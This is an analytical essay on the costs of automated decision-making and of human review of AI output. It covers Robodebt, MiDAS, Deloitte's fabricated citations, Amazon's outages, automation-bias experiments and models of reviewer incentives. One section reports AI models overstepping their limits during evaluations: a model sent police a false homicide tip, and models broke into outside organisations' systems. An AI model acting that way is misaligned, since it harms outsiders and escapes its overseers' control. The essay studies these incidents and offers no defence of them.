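Robodebt's fault was known early. LSJ, a lawyers' magazine, reports that the Department of Social Services warned in January and February 2015 that the plan needed a change in the law. The cabinet proposal did not disclose that the scheme would use averaging, and the Royal Commission found it misleading. By the end of 2016 the public was heavily criticising the scheme, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), yet the government kept using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019. Community Legal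 Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that tribunals had struck down averaging in many individual cases by then.

This history limits what Robodebt shows about human review. A clerk checking each debt notice under instructions to use averaging would have approved nearly all of them. The scheme needed someone who had the authority to stop it and was willing to listen to the tribunals.

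The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to AAP. Accounts of the final bill differ. Chronicle.lu reports a total of A$2.4 billion in repayment and compensation, which is roughly the sum of the A$1.76 billion in forgiven debts reported in The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* and the cost of the two class-action settlements. RNZ (2025) gives a smaller figure for the debts, with A$720 million that people had paid and A$400 million that the government had demanded.

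Most of either total is money the government was never entitled to, so leaving it out gives a better estimate of what the mistake cost. The settlement figures below come from Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, and the figure for the inquiry's budget comes from APRA.

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation paid in 2022, under the settlement of 2020 | about A$112 million |
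| Further compensation, agreed in 2025 and approved in June 2026 | A$475 million |
| Claimants' legal costs in the new settlement | A$13.5 million |
| Administering the new settlement | up to A$60 million |
| Royal Commission (budget) | about A$30 million |
| Total | about A$690 million |

The total omits the cost of running the scheme, of refunding nearly 400,000 people and of paying the government's own lawyers. It also excludes any savings, but the government had to give up the debts it had based on averaging, so those debts cannot have produced the billions it hoped for. Some of the staff savings have also been lost. In a statement quoted by AAP, the government refers to "literally thousands" of new permanent public service posts.

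The victims have received little so far. The A$112 million averages A$280 each across 400,000 people. Gordon Legal, the law firm administering the new settlement, expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia. The firm does not expect to start paying people who chose an individual assessment until mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. Group members who had not registered by the final deadline in May 2026 will get nothing from the new settlement.

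Some of the harm cannot be compensated. Chronicle.lu reports that the Royal Commission found that Robodebt had caused several suicides, and that it heard from mothers whose children had died after receiving debt notices. The attorney-general told parliament that the scheme had cost taxpayers over a billion dollars, but that its most significant harm could not be measured in money (Attorney-General's Department, *Questions without notice*).

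### MiDAS

Michigan had good reason to want a better system for detecting unemployment fraud. Unemployment in the state had reached 15.3%, and its unemployment agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). A state audit estimated that mistakes and fraud had cost US$260 million while the agency struggled with a large number of claims (Michigan Public, *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office*, 2011). The state presumably expected much of the saving from a better system to come from recovering some of that money.

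Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. Government Technology reports that MiDAS decided fraud cases without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, including some that dated back to 2007. The agency has acknowledged that about 20,000 of the accusations were false, while Bridge Michigan gives a higher figure of 40,000 people with valid claims. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of the 53,633 fraud cases MiDAS had flagged and found that 93% of the findings it reviewed were wrong.

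The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused of fraud, so they could not appeal in time (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). Only 8% of the appeals that went ahead upheld the finding of fraud. An agency that watched only the number of appeals would have thought the system far more accurate than it was. Innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17 (2016).

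In autumn 2015 the agency said that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. Michigan agreed to a US$20 million settlement in 2022, or about US$1,000 for each of the 20,000 people, and the Ford School notes that they waited almost nine years for it. The state also awarded a US$78 million contract to replace MiDAS. Only part of that sum counts as a cost of automating without review, since a system of that age would have needed replacing eventually.

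### A consultant's report with invented sources

Deloitte, which won the Michigan contract, later made an expensive AI error of its own. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte Australia to report on the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report, which the department published in July 2025, cited academic papers that do not exist and contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment (Fortune, 2025).

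Neither Deloitte nor the department (DEWR) caught these errors, though both had the chance. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed them and alerted the media. Emails released by DEWR show an official passing on a media enquiry to Deloitte and asking for a response the same day. Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, and apologised for the report in a letter to the head of the department (Deloitte, 2025).

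Checking the references would have been cheap. Suppose there were 150 and each took five minutes to look up. At an assumed but plausible rate of A$200 an hour, the check would cost A$2,500. If it reliably exposes fake references, it pays for itself whenever the chance of a A$97,000 refund is above about 2.6%, even before counting damage to the firm's reputation. Deloitte's loss was small because the client could read a corrected version. If the government had already changed its penalties because of a fabricated court judgment, the refund would not have covered much of the harm.

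### Amazon's outages

Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about whether AI was to blame for a series of outages at the company in late 2025 and early 2026.

The earlier dispute concerns Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. In *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, the *Financial Times* reported two disruptions in which engineers had let AI tools make changes. Employees told the newspaper that the tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. The newspaper's sources said that in one of the incidents Amazon's coding agent Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*.

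Amazon acknowledged one disruption in December 2025, which affected a single service in parts of mainland China. It blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions and said that its AI coding tool, Kiro, asks for authorisation by default. In a statement quoted by GeekWire, Amazon argued that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem, and it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The *Financial Times* had quoted Amazon as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", so the dispute may partly be about what counts as AWS. On either account, broad permissions allowed a tool to make a damaging change to a live system.

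In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website and app went down for nearly six hours. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* (*Financial Times*) reported that a senior executive had called engineers to a meeting about recent outages. His briefing note stated that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Fortune (2026) relays the *Financial Times*'s report that it had seen two versions of a document prepared for the meeting, and that the reference to AI had been deleted from the later one.

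Amazon denies most of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon regards the cause as "unrelated to AI" and says that its systems let a user error spread further than it should have. It adds that the *Financial Times* has corrected some of its initial claims.

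Some later accounts omit this dispute. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, for example, states as fact that Amazon introduced extra senior reviews. Amazon has also said it has no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out that the company has released no data that would let outsiders check this. They would need to know how many changes engineers made with and without AI, and how often each kind caused an outage.

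By Amazon's own account, an engineer received the bad advice and could have questioned it but acted on it anyway, so this was hardly automation without people. A second reviewer might have caught the mistake, or might have trusted the same wiki. A sign-off rule would also take up the time of the most experienced engineers, at a company that had laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*. Neither side has published a figure for the lost sales, some of which Amazon presumably recovered when customers came back.

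### When outsiders bear the cost

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real killing to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, which reported seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page did not describe a suspect.

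Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. Apparently nobody looked at what the model had sent until 28 September, ten weeks later, and the police heard about it on 7 or 8 October. The Philadelphia Police Department called the delay "unacceptable".

The financial cost seems to have been tiny. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the tip site had marked the message as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective spent time on it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". But the spam filter belonged to the police, and Anthropic could not have known it would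 work. If it had failed, officers would have investigated an invented sighting, and a grieving family might have heard of a new lead. These harms would have been externalities, because they would not have appeared in Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic did bear a cost after the discovery, because it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Other tests in 2026 did more damage. Three Anthropic models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during hacking exercises, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other, and the test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic found the break-ins only when it reviewed 141,000 past test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. A follow-up letter published by US Rep. Casar's office asked whether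 anyone had kept network logs and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them".

In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the testers had disabled the model's usual safeguards against hacking. No one has published the total that those affected spent investigating and repairing their systems.

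### From cases to error rates

Automated decisions usually make the news only when they fail. Allianz processed nearly half of its German pet claims in 2025 without anyone reading them, and there was no public inquiry. If 1,000 organisations automate a decision and five of them fail badly, the published cases will be those five. Such cases help to estimate L, the loss from an error in the value-of-review formula, and show how a fault spreads, but they are almost useless for estimating p, the error rate.

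Selection also works in the opposite direction, because some failures never come to light. The Philadelphia police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. Michigan's poor notices reduced the number of appeals. Customers whom an insurer wrongly refuses may give up. Published cases therefore probably exaggerate how often automation fails badly and miss many of its smaller failures.

A count of failures is more informative alongside a count of attempts, which few organisations publish. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts (records of what its models had done). An automated scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found four break-ins, all already known to Anthropic, and nothing else as severe.

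Neither rate, four in 481 million runs or nine in 43, is much use to an ordinary business. Most of the 481 million runs probably had no way to harm an outsider, whereas the 43 combined a hacking task with open internet access. An earlier, narrower search had also missed one of the four break-ins, which took place in January and came to light only in August. The Philadelphia tip, which was less serious, surfaced after Anthropic had published the larger search's results.

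The cases are also limited evidence for human review, because people were involved in several of them. Deloitte's staff could have looked up the references. Amazon's engineer read the bad advice before acting on it. Ministers and officials kept Robodebt going after lawyers and tribunals had objected. MiDAS comes closest to a comparison of automation with and without people. Besides the fully automated cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed about 28,000 fraud findings in which staff had played some part. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year.

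The error rate was 47.5% when staff were involved, which is still terrible but much better than the 93% in the automated cases that Michigan re-examined. If about 20,000 false findings made up that 93%, there were about 21,500 automated cases. At 47.5%, those cases would have produced about 10,200 false findings, so involving staff might have prevented roughly half of the harm. This assumes that the two groups of cases were equally difficult, which nobody has shown, and staff may have received clearer or harder cases.

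The harm done by automation is the difference between its errors and those of the process it replaced. Michigan's earlier process let through an estimated US$260 million in mistakes and fraud. Slow investigation can also hurt people. In December 2022, after the pandemic, the same agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Some of those claims were surely fraudulent, but honest claimants were also waiting for money they needed. For the insurer, if handlers working alone get 3% of claims wrong and the system gets 2% wrong, full automation prevents 1,000 errors on 100,000 claims a year, even though the remaining 2,000 may attract worse publicity.

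That comparison holds the number of decisions fixed, but automation often increases it. An investigator who has to gather payslips can pursue only so many people and will probably start with the strongest cases. When an accusation takes almost no work, an agency can also pursue weak cases, going back years. Even a system with the same error rate as the old staff would then wrongly accuse many more people.

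## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

The earlier examples assumed that the insurer's handlers catch 60% of errors and wrongly overturn 2% of correct drafts. In experiments, both rates vary widely. Some groups rarely follow wrong advice, while others accept most of it. The share of correct advice that people overturn is often much higher than 2%.

### The European Commission's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory AI system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly,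 Germans, while a "fair" model used neither.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. About a third worked alone, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants followed the generic model as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women, but those using the generic model favoured men. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

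However, even when a model clearly favoured one applicant, the participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers paid them according to how well their chosen applicants had performed, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the model. They rejected a lot of useful advice without preventing the discrimination.

The payments may have discouraged participants from correcting the generic model, which predicted performance better than the fair one (about 91% accuracy against 85%). Many workplaces have the same conflict between incentives and fairness. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

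### Accepting wrong advice

People may also pick up a bias from an AI system that they don't show without it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people four minutes at a time to pick three of five candidates for a job interview. Without AI, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time, whether or not the preference matched common stereotypes.

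*People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes a hiring experiment in which the candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI never meant picking a worse one. The experiment shows how easily a recommendation can sway a close decision, but not how often people miss an obvious mistake. It also shows that reviewing decisions one at a time is a poor defence against bias, because each choice was defensible by itself and the pattern appeared only in the totals.

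Medical experiments come closer to measuring a catch rate, because the cases have right answers. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tested 259 US clinicians on written cases of patients struggling to breathe. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The main results cover the AI predictions the researchers marked as potentially harmful, and nearly nine in ten of these were wrong.

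Clinicians who did not see the AI's wrong predictions made the right decision 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who did. Each decision was a yes or a no, so clinicians who saw a wrong prediction and still decided correctly were nearly always disagreeing with the AI. They therefore caught roughly half of its errors. Seeing the wrong predictions reduced the share of correct decisions by about a fifth. The drop was 10 percentage points for physicians and 18 for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter.

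Training people to use AI does not seem to stop them from missing its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. Physicians could choose to consult a chatbot, and the researchers inserted errors into the advice it offered half of them on three of the six cases. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, this group's diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for physicians whose chatbot made no errors. If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, accuracy on those cases was about 23 points lower.

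An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing what they believed was an AI system's rating. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
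|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists missed more than half of the AI's errors. But after ten correct suggestions in a row, 30% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept from a real product.

Other studies have found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by hurrying. The evidence for automation bias was usually much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, so Dratsch's radiologists are something of an exception.

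Two studies of real work found little sign of automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' cases for specialists. Statistical tests could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from the notes of those who did not, so wholesale copying seems unlikely. This does not show that the doctors would have caught a serious error. In child protection, Fogliato and colleagues found that social workers changed their decisions when they had a risk-scoring tool, but showed no significant automation bias or aversion to the tool (cited in Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025, *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*).

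### Overturning correct advice

People often cite Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment with 181 professional recruiters as evidence that better AI makes people careless. Each recruiter judged 44 job applications by the applicant's likely mathematical ability. Some had an AI system that was right 85% of the time, some had one that was right 75%, and some had none. In the book *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with the better AI became lazy and made worse decisions than those with the weaker AI or no AI.

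In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) checked this account against Dell'Acqua's working paper. By Collins's reading, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The better AI helped slightly less than the weaker one, but it did not make recruiters less accurate than they were without AI. The gap between the two AI groups was statistically significant only on a measure that accounted for recruiters' confidence. Collins doubts that the gap would replicate, partly because the researchers described the two systems in different words as well as giving different accuracy figures.

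Collins thinks it is more important to compare the recruiters with the AI alone, which would have scored 85%. The recruiters scored 74.4%, so they must have overturned at least an eighth of its correct recommendations, and more if they caught any of its errors. With a false override rate of one eighth, the insurer's break-even error rate would rise from 1.5% to 5.6%. Claims handlers reviewing a finished draft would probably overturn fewer correct decisions than recruiters making their own choice with AI advice.

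Experts also underuse good advice. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) varied whether radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and the patient's clinical history. Seeing the clinical history improved their diagnoses, but seeing the predictions did not on average. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight and did not account for the overlap between its information and their own.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. An organisation that measured only the average effect of overrides would conclude that they are harmful. It might do better to find out which reviewers should have the power to make them.

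### What good reviewers have

The better judges in Angelova and colleagues' study seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found something similar at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault gave some calls the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding the system's recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They could also draw on what the caller had told them.

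Physical common sense is another kind of information. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. The person caught 12% of the agents' errors in two of them and 26% in the third, though the agents had caught many of the errors themselves. The agents mostly diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made sense. In one case, the person noticed that the measurements fell on a 0.05 mm grid although the team had allowed steps as small as 0.01 mm, which exposed a fault in the program. A claims handler who can telephone the plumber likewise has a chance of finding errors that rereading the draft would not reveal.

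Reviewers may also do better if they reach their own view before they see the AI's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer, saw advice and could then switch. The rate of switching to follow wrong advice was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These rates are far lower than the error rates of Dratsch's radiologists, who saw the suggestion first, but the tasks were very different, so the order alone doesn't explain the gap. A claims handler who decides every claim before seeing the AI's view saves no time, so an insurer would probably want this only for large claims or for a sample.

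*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that earlier research disagrees about whether time pressure makes the bias worse. The effort needed to make a correction does seem to matter. In a randomised experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. If an insurer lets handlers approve a draft with one click but makes them fill in a form to change it, they will probably make fewer changes, including fewer good ones.

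Better tools can make checks faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people reviewing debt cases in which the defendant had not responded. It pointed them to the relevant passages in the court file. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88%, and reviewers spent over 25% less time on each legal requirement. They also made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed.

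A citation helps because the reviewer can check it, whereas an explanation that merely sounds convincing may not help. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations of an AI system's reasoning do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues write that some users take the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and that experienced developers may assume code is correct because it passes its tests.

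Reviewers also need to find out whether they were right. The professionals in the Commission's experiment complained that they got no feedback on their own decisions or the AI's. Ordinary work also provides little feedback, since a claims handler who pays a claim against the system's recommendation may never learn whether it was fraudulent. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey, included 141 British family doctors who use AI to write up consultations. Of these doctors, 44% said they find errors in 10–30% of the documents, and 41% said they correct nearly every document. These self-reports are limited evidence of how well doctors catch errors, because some of the corrections may be matters of style and doctors cannot report the errors they missed.

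### Errors that leave no trace

A reviewer can check an error that appears in the output, such as an invented court case, against a database. Omissions are harder to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that nothing in a legal draft shows what is absent from it, so a reviewer can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. The burst-pipe draft could contain only true statements and still leave out the clause that covers the customer.

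*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested how well AI systems catch omissions in AI-written medical notes. The systems did poorly when asked for an overall judgement of a note. They did better when they first listed the facts from the doctor-patient conversation and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the best method caught only a little over a third of the notes with an omission at a tolerable rate of false alarms. A checklist made from the source documents before anyone opens the draft might help human reviewers in the same way, but the study did not test this.

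Even errors that are easy to catch get through if nobody checks, as Deloitte's invented references did. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a lawyer's filing that cited decisions that did not exist. The trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later set aside. People are more likely to skip checks when a system makes few errors. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on AI-written clinical summaries that found invented content in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. At that rate, a doctor could read dozens of summaries without seeing any invented content.

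### The scaling paradox

How carefully people check an AI system's work depends on how good they think the system is, and they may be wrong about that. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model a worker with a fixed number of hours who decides how long to spend on each task. More time per task means fewer failures but also fewer tasks completed.

In a simple version, the worker has 100 hours and each task takes one hour to set up. The AI gets a task right with probability a. The worker then spends t hours on review, which fixes a wrong output with probability 1 − e^(−t), so that one hour fixes 63% of wrong outputs. The expected number of correct tasks is:

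100 × [1 − (1 − a)·e^(−t)] / (1 + t)

The worker chooses t to maximise this number, using what they believe a to be. The table gives the results for five combinations of the true and believed values of a.

| True AI accuracy | Accuracy the worker believes | Review hours per task | Correct tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no useful AI) | 0% | 1.15 | 32 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.81 | 36 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 | 20 |
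| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| 50% | 0% | 1.15 | 39 |

If the AI improves from useless to 20% accurate and the worker knows it, output rises from 32 correct tasks to 36. If the worker believes it is 50% accurate, they stop reviewing and finish 100 tasks instead of 47, but only 20 are correct. The AI would have to exceed 32% accuracy before this worker produced more than they did without it. Qi and Wang prove that if people overestimate AI strongly enough, there is always some range in which a better system lowers output. Underestimating it is less dangerous because output still rises as the AI improves, though more slowly, since workers spend time on checks they no longer need.

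The employer does even worse, because it pays for the AI on every task and so prefers fewer tasks with more review. Qi and Wang point out that a little scepticism among staff can raise profits because it makes them check more. They also criticise firms that assess employees by how much they use AI, which may encourage staff to trust it too much.

The paradox would disappear if people learned the system's true accuracy, but Qi and Wang give several reasons why they may not. Performance varies from task to task, new AI models arrive every few months, and people often find out whether the AI was right only when they followed it. The model leaves out false overrides and assumes that the human and the AI fail independently. If people tend to miss the same errors the AI makes, review is worth less than the table suggests. No experiment has yet measured the whole curve. Dell'Acqua's results fit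 it only loosely, since the gap between his two AI groups was one percentage point.

### When the AI alone does better

When an AI system alone is more accurate than either the reviewer alone or the two together, mandatory review lowers quality and costs money. This is no longer rare. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Pairs tended to do better than the person alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

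*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those who could consult a chatbot scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those who could not. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. Obidzinski and Oytana report an earlier estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that an algorithm for bail decisions could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people. The objection to human oversight has probably grown stronger since these studies, because AI systems have improved a great deal and people have not.

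Most of these experiments, however, tested people who took advice from an AI rather than people who reviewed its finished decisions. The physicians could ask the chatbot whatever they liked and ignore its answers. A reviewer who overturns the AI's decision only when there is specific evidence against it would presumably preserve more of the AI's accuracy.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide when some errors cost far more than others. Suppose the insurer's system gets 200 of 10,000 claims wrong. Ten of these errors cost €50,000 each, and the other 190 cost €500 each. If handlers catch 60% of both kinds but wrongly overturn 2% of the correct drafts, at €500 each, errors rise from 200 to 276 and accuracy falls from 98% to 97.2%. The insurer still saves €179,000 after paying for the reviews.

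This reply fails if reviewers overturn more than about 5.7% of correct drafts, because the saving then disappears. The recruiters overturned at least 12.5%. High stakes may make people more inclined to override. Qi and Wang cite an experiment by Filiz and colleagues in which 71% of participants chose to rely on an algorithm for less serious decisions, but only 51% for more serious ones. None of the studies above shows that people are especially good at catching the rare, expensive errors.

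An organisation may keep a person involved for reasons other than accuracy, such as giving a refused claimant someone who can answer for the decision. But this does not require the person to second-guess every output.

Most organisations would do better with selective review, although similar systems can need very different amounts of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%. At the insurer, that difference would amount to 960 claims a year.

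The respiratory study shows that selective review can have large side effects. When the AI withheld its doubtful predictions, clinicians' accuracy recovered only from 50% to 55%, and they failed to give 42% of the treatments patients needed, compared with 31% without AI. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Clinicians who had used such tools before were much less prone to this, so practice may help, though they also differed from the others in age and profession.

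## Why more reliable AI makes careful review harder to pay for

Looking for errors is tedious, and reviewers find fewer of them as an AI system improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that the cost of keeping a reviewer attentive therefore rises as the system becomes more reliable. A claims handler who approves every AI draft will soon stand out if one in ten is wrong. But if only one in a thousand is wrong, that handler is right 99.9% of the time and a colleague who catches half the errors is right 99.95% of the time, so an employer who pays for accuracy can hardly tell them apart.

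Even if a person and an AI system would produce the best results together, a rational firm may not use them that way. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, argues that the firm may limit or delay its use of the system, let it run alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people alert. Athey and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion about less reliable AI by asking who should have the final say.

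### What it costs to pay for accuracy

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version of the result. In its model, the AI system is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which the employer cannot see, and corrects a wrong output with probability q(e). The finished output is therefore right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). Effort costs the reviewer c(e). Each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the last and raises the chance of correction by no more than the last did. The reviewer knows the error rate and the payment rule, and chooses the effort that leaves them best off. The employer can pay a bonus but cannot impose a fine.

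In the simplest case, effort is the catch rate, so q(e) = e, and it costs the reviewer e²/2. If the employer pays R for each correct output, the reviewer's expected gain from a case is:

R × (1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2

Extra effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at the rate R·p and the burden of the work at the rate e. The reviewer adds effort until the two rates are equal, at e = R·p. To keep the catch rate at 50%, the employer must set R at 0.5/p.

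To put this in euros for the insurer, suppose that full attention to one claim costs a handler €8 in time and effort, which makes one unit in the model worth €16. As before, an uncaught error costs €2,000. The calculation leaves out false overrides because the model has none.

| AI error rate | Pay per correct draft (R) | In euros | Loss prevented per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | €160 | €50 |
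| 1% | 50 | €800 | €10 |
| 0.1% | 500 | €8,000 | €1 |

No insurer would pay these amounts. Nearly all of the money rewards the handler for the AI system's work. At an error rate of 0.1%, a handler who approves everything expects to earn 499.50 units per draft and one who catches half the errors expects 499.75, so the whole incentive to review carefully is 0.25 units per draft.

If the insurer could see effort and pay for it directly, half attention would cost only €2 a claim, and review would be worth its cost at any error rate above 0.2%. When the insurer can pay only for correct drafts, the break-even error rate is almost 9%. Most claims handlers earn a salary, so R is best understood as everything that depends on their accuracy, including promotion and keeping the job.

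### Spot checks and cleverer bonuses

Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises by a fixed amount for each correct output (a linear scheme), expected pay must be at least C/p, where C depends on the effort the employer wants. They call this result incentive collapse.

Spot checks are a linear scheme too. If the insurer audits one draft in ten and pays only for audited drafts that turn out to be right, then at a 1% error rate only one draft in a thousand is both wrong and audited. The payment for each correct audited draft therefore has to be ten times as large, and the expected cost does not change. Auditing a sample saves the insurer the expense of establishing the right answer to every claim, but it does not make attention cheaper. Comparing each handler's answers with a colleague's has the same problem.

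For more complicated schemes, such as a bonus that rises steeply near perfect accuracy, Yin and colleagues prove a weaker bound. Expected pay must be at least C·log(1/p) for a reviewer who values every euro equally. When errors are rare, even perfect effort can raise final accuracy, x, only by p, so expected pay has to climb steeply as x approaches 1, with a slope of at least C/(1 − x). Adding up those slopes gives the logarithm, which grows without limit as errors become rarer.

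But when the error rate p falls from 5% to 0.1%, 1/p rises fifty-fold while log(1/p) only a little more than doubles, so "collapse" seems a strong word. The proof also requires one payment rule to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can pay less by judging many cases together. At 0.1%, the insurer could offer a single bonus of 824 units if 1,000 consecutive drafts are all correct. A handler who approves everything has a 37% chance of winning it, and one who catches half the errors has a 61% chance. Catching half is then the handler's best choice, and the expected cost is about 0.5 units a draft instead of 500.

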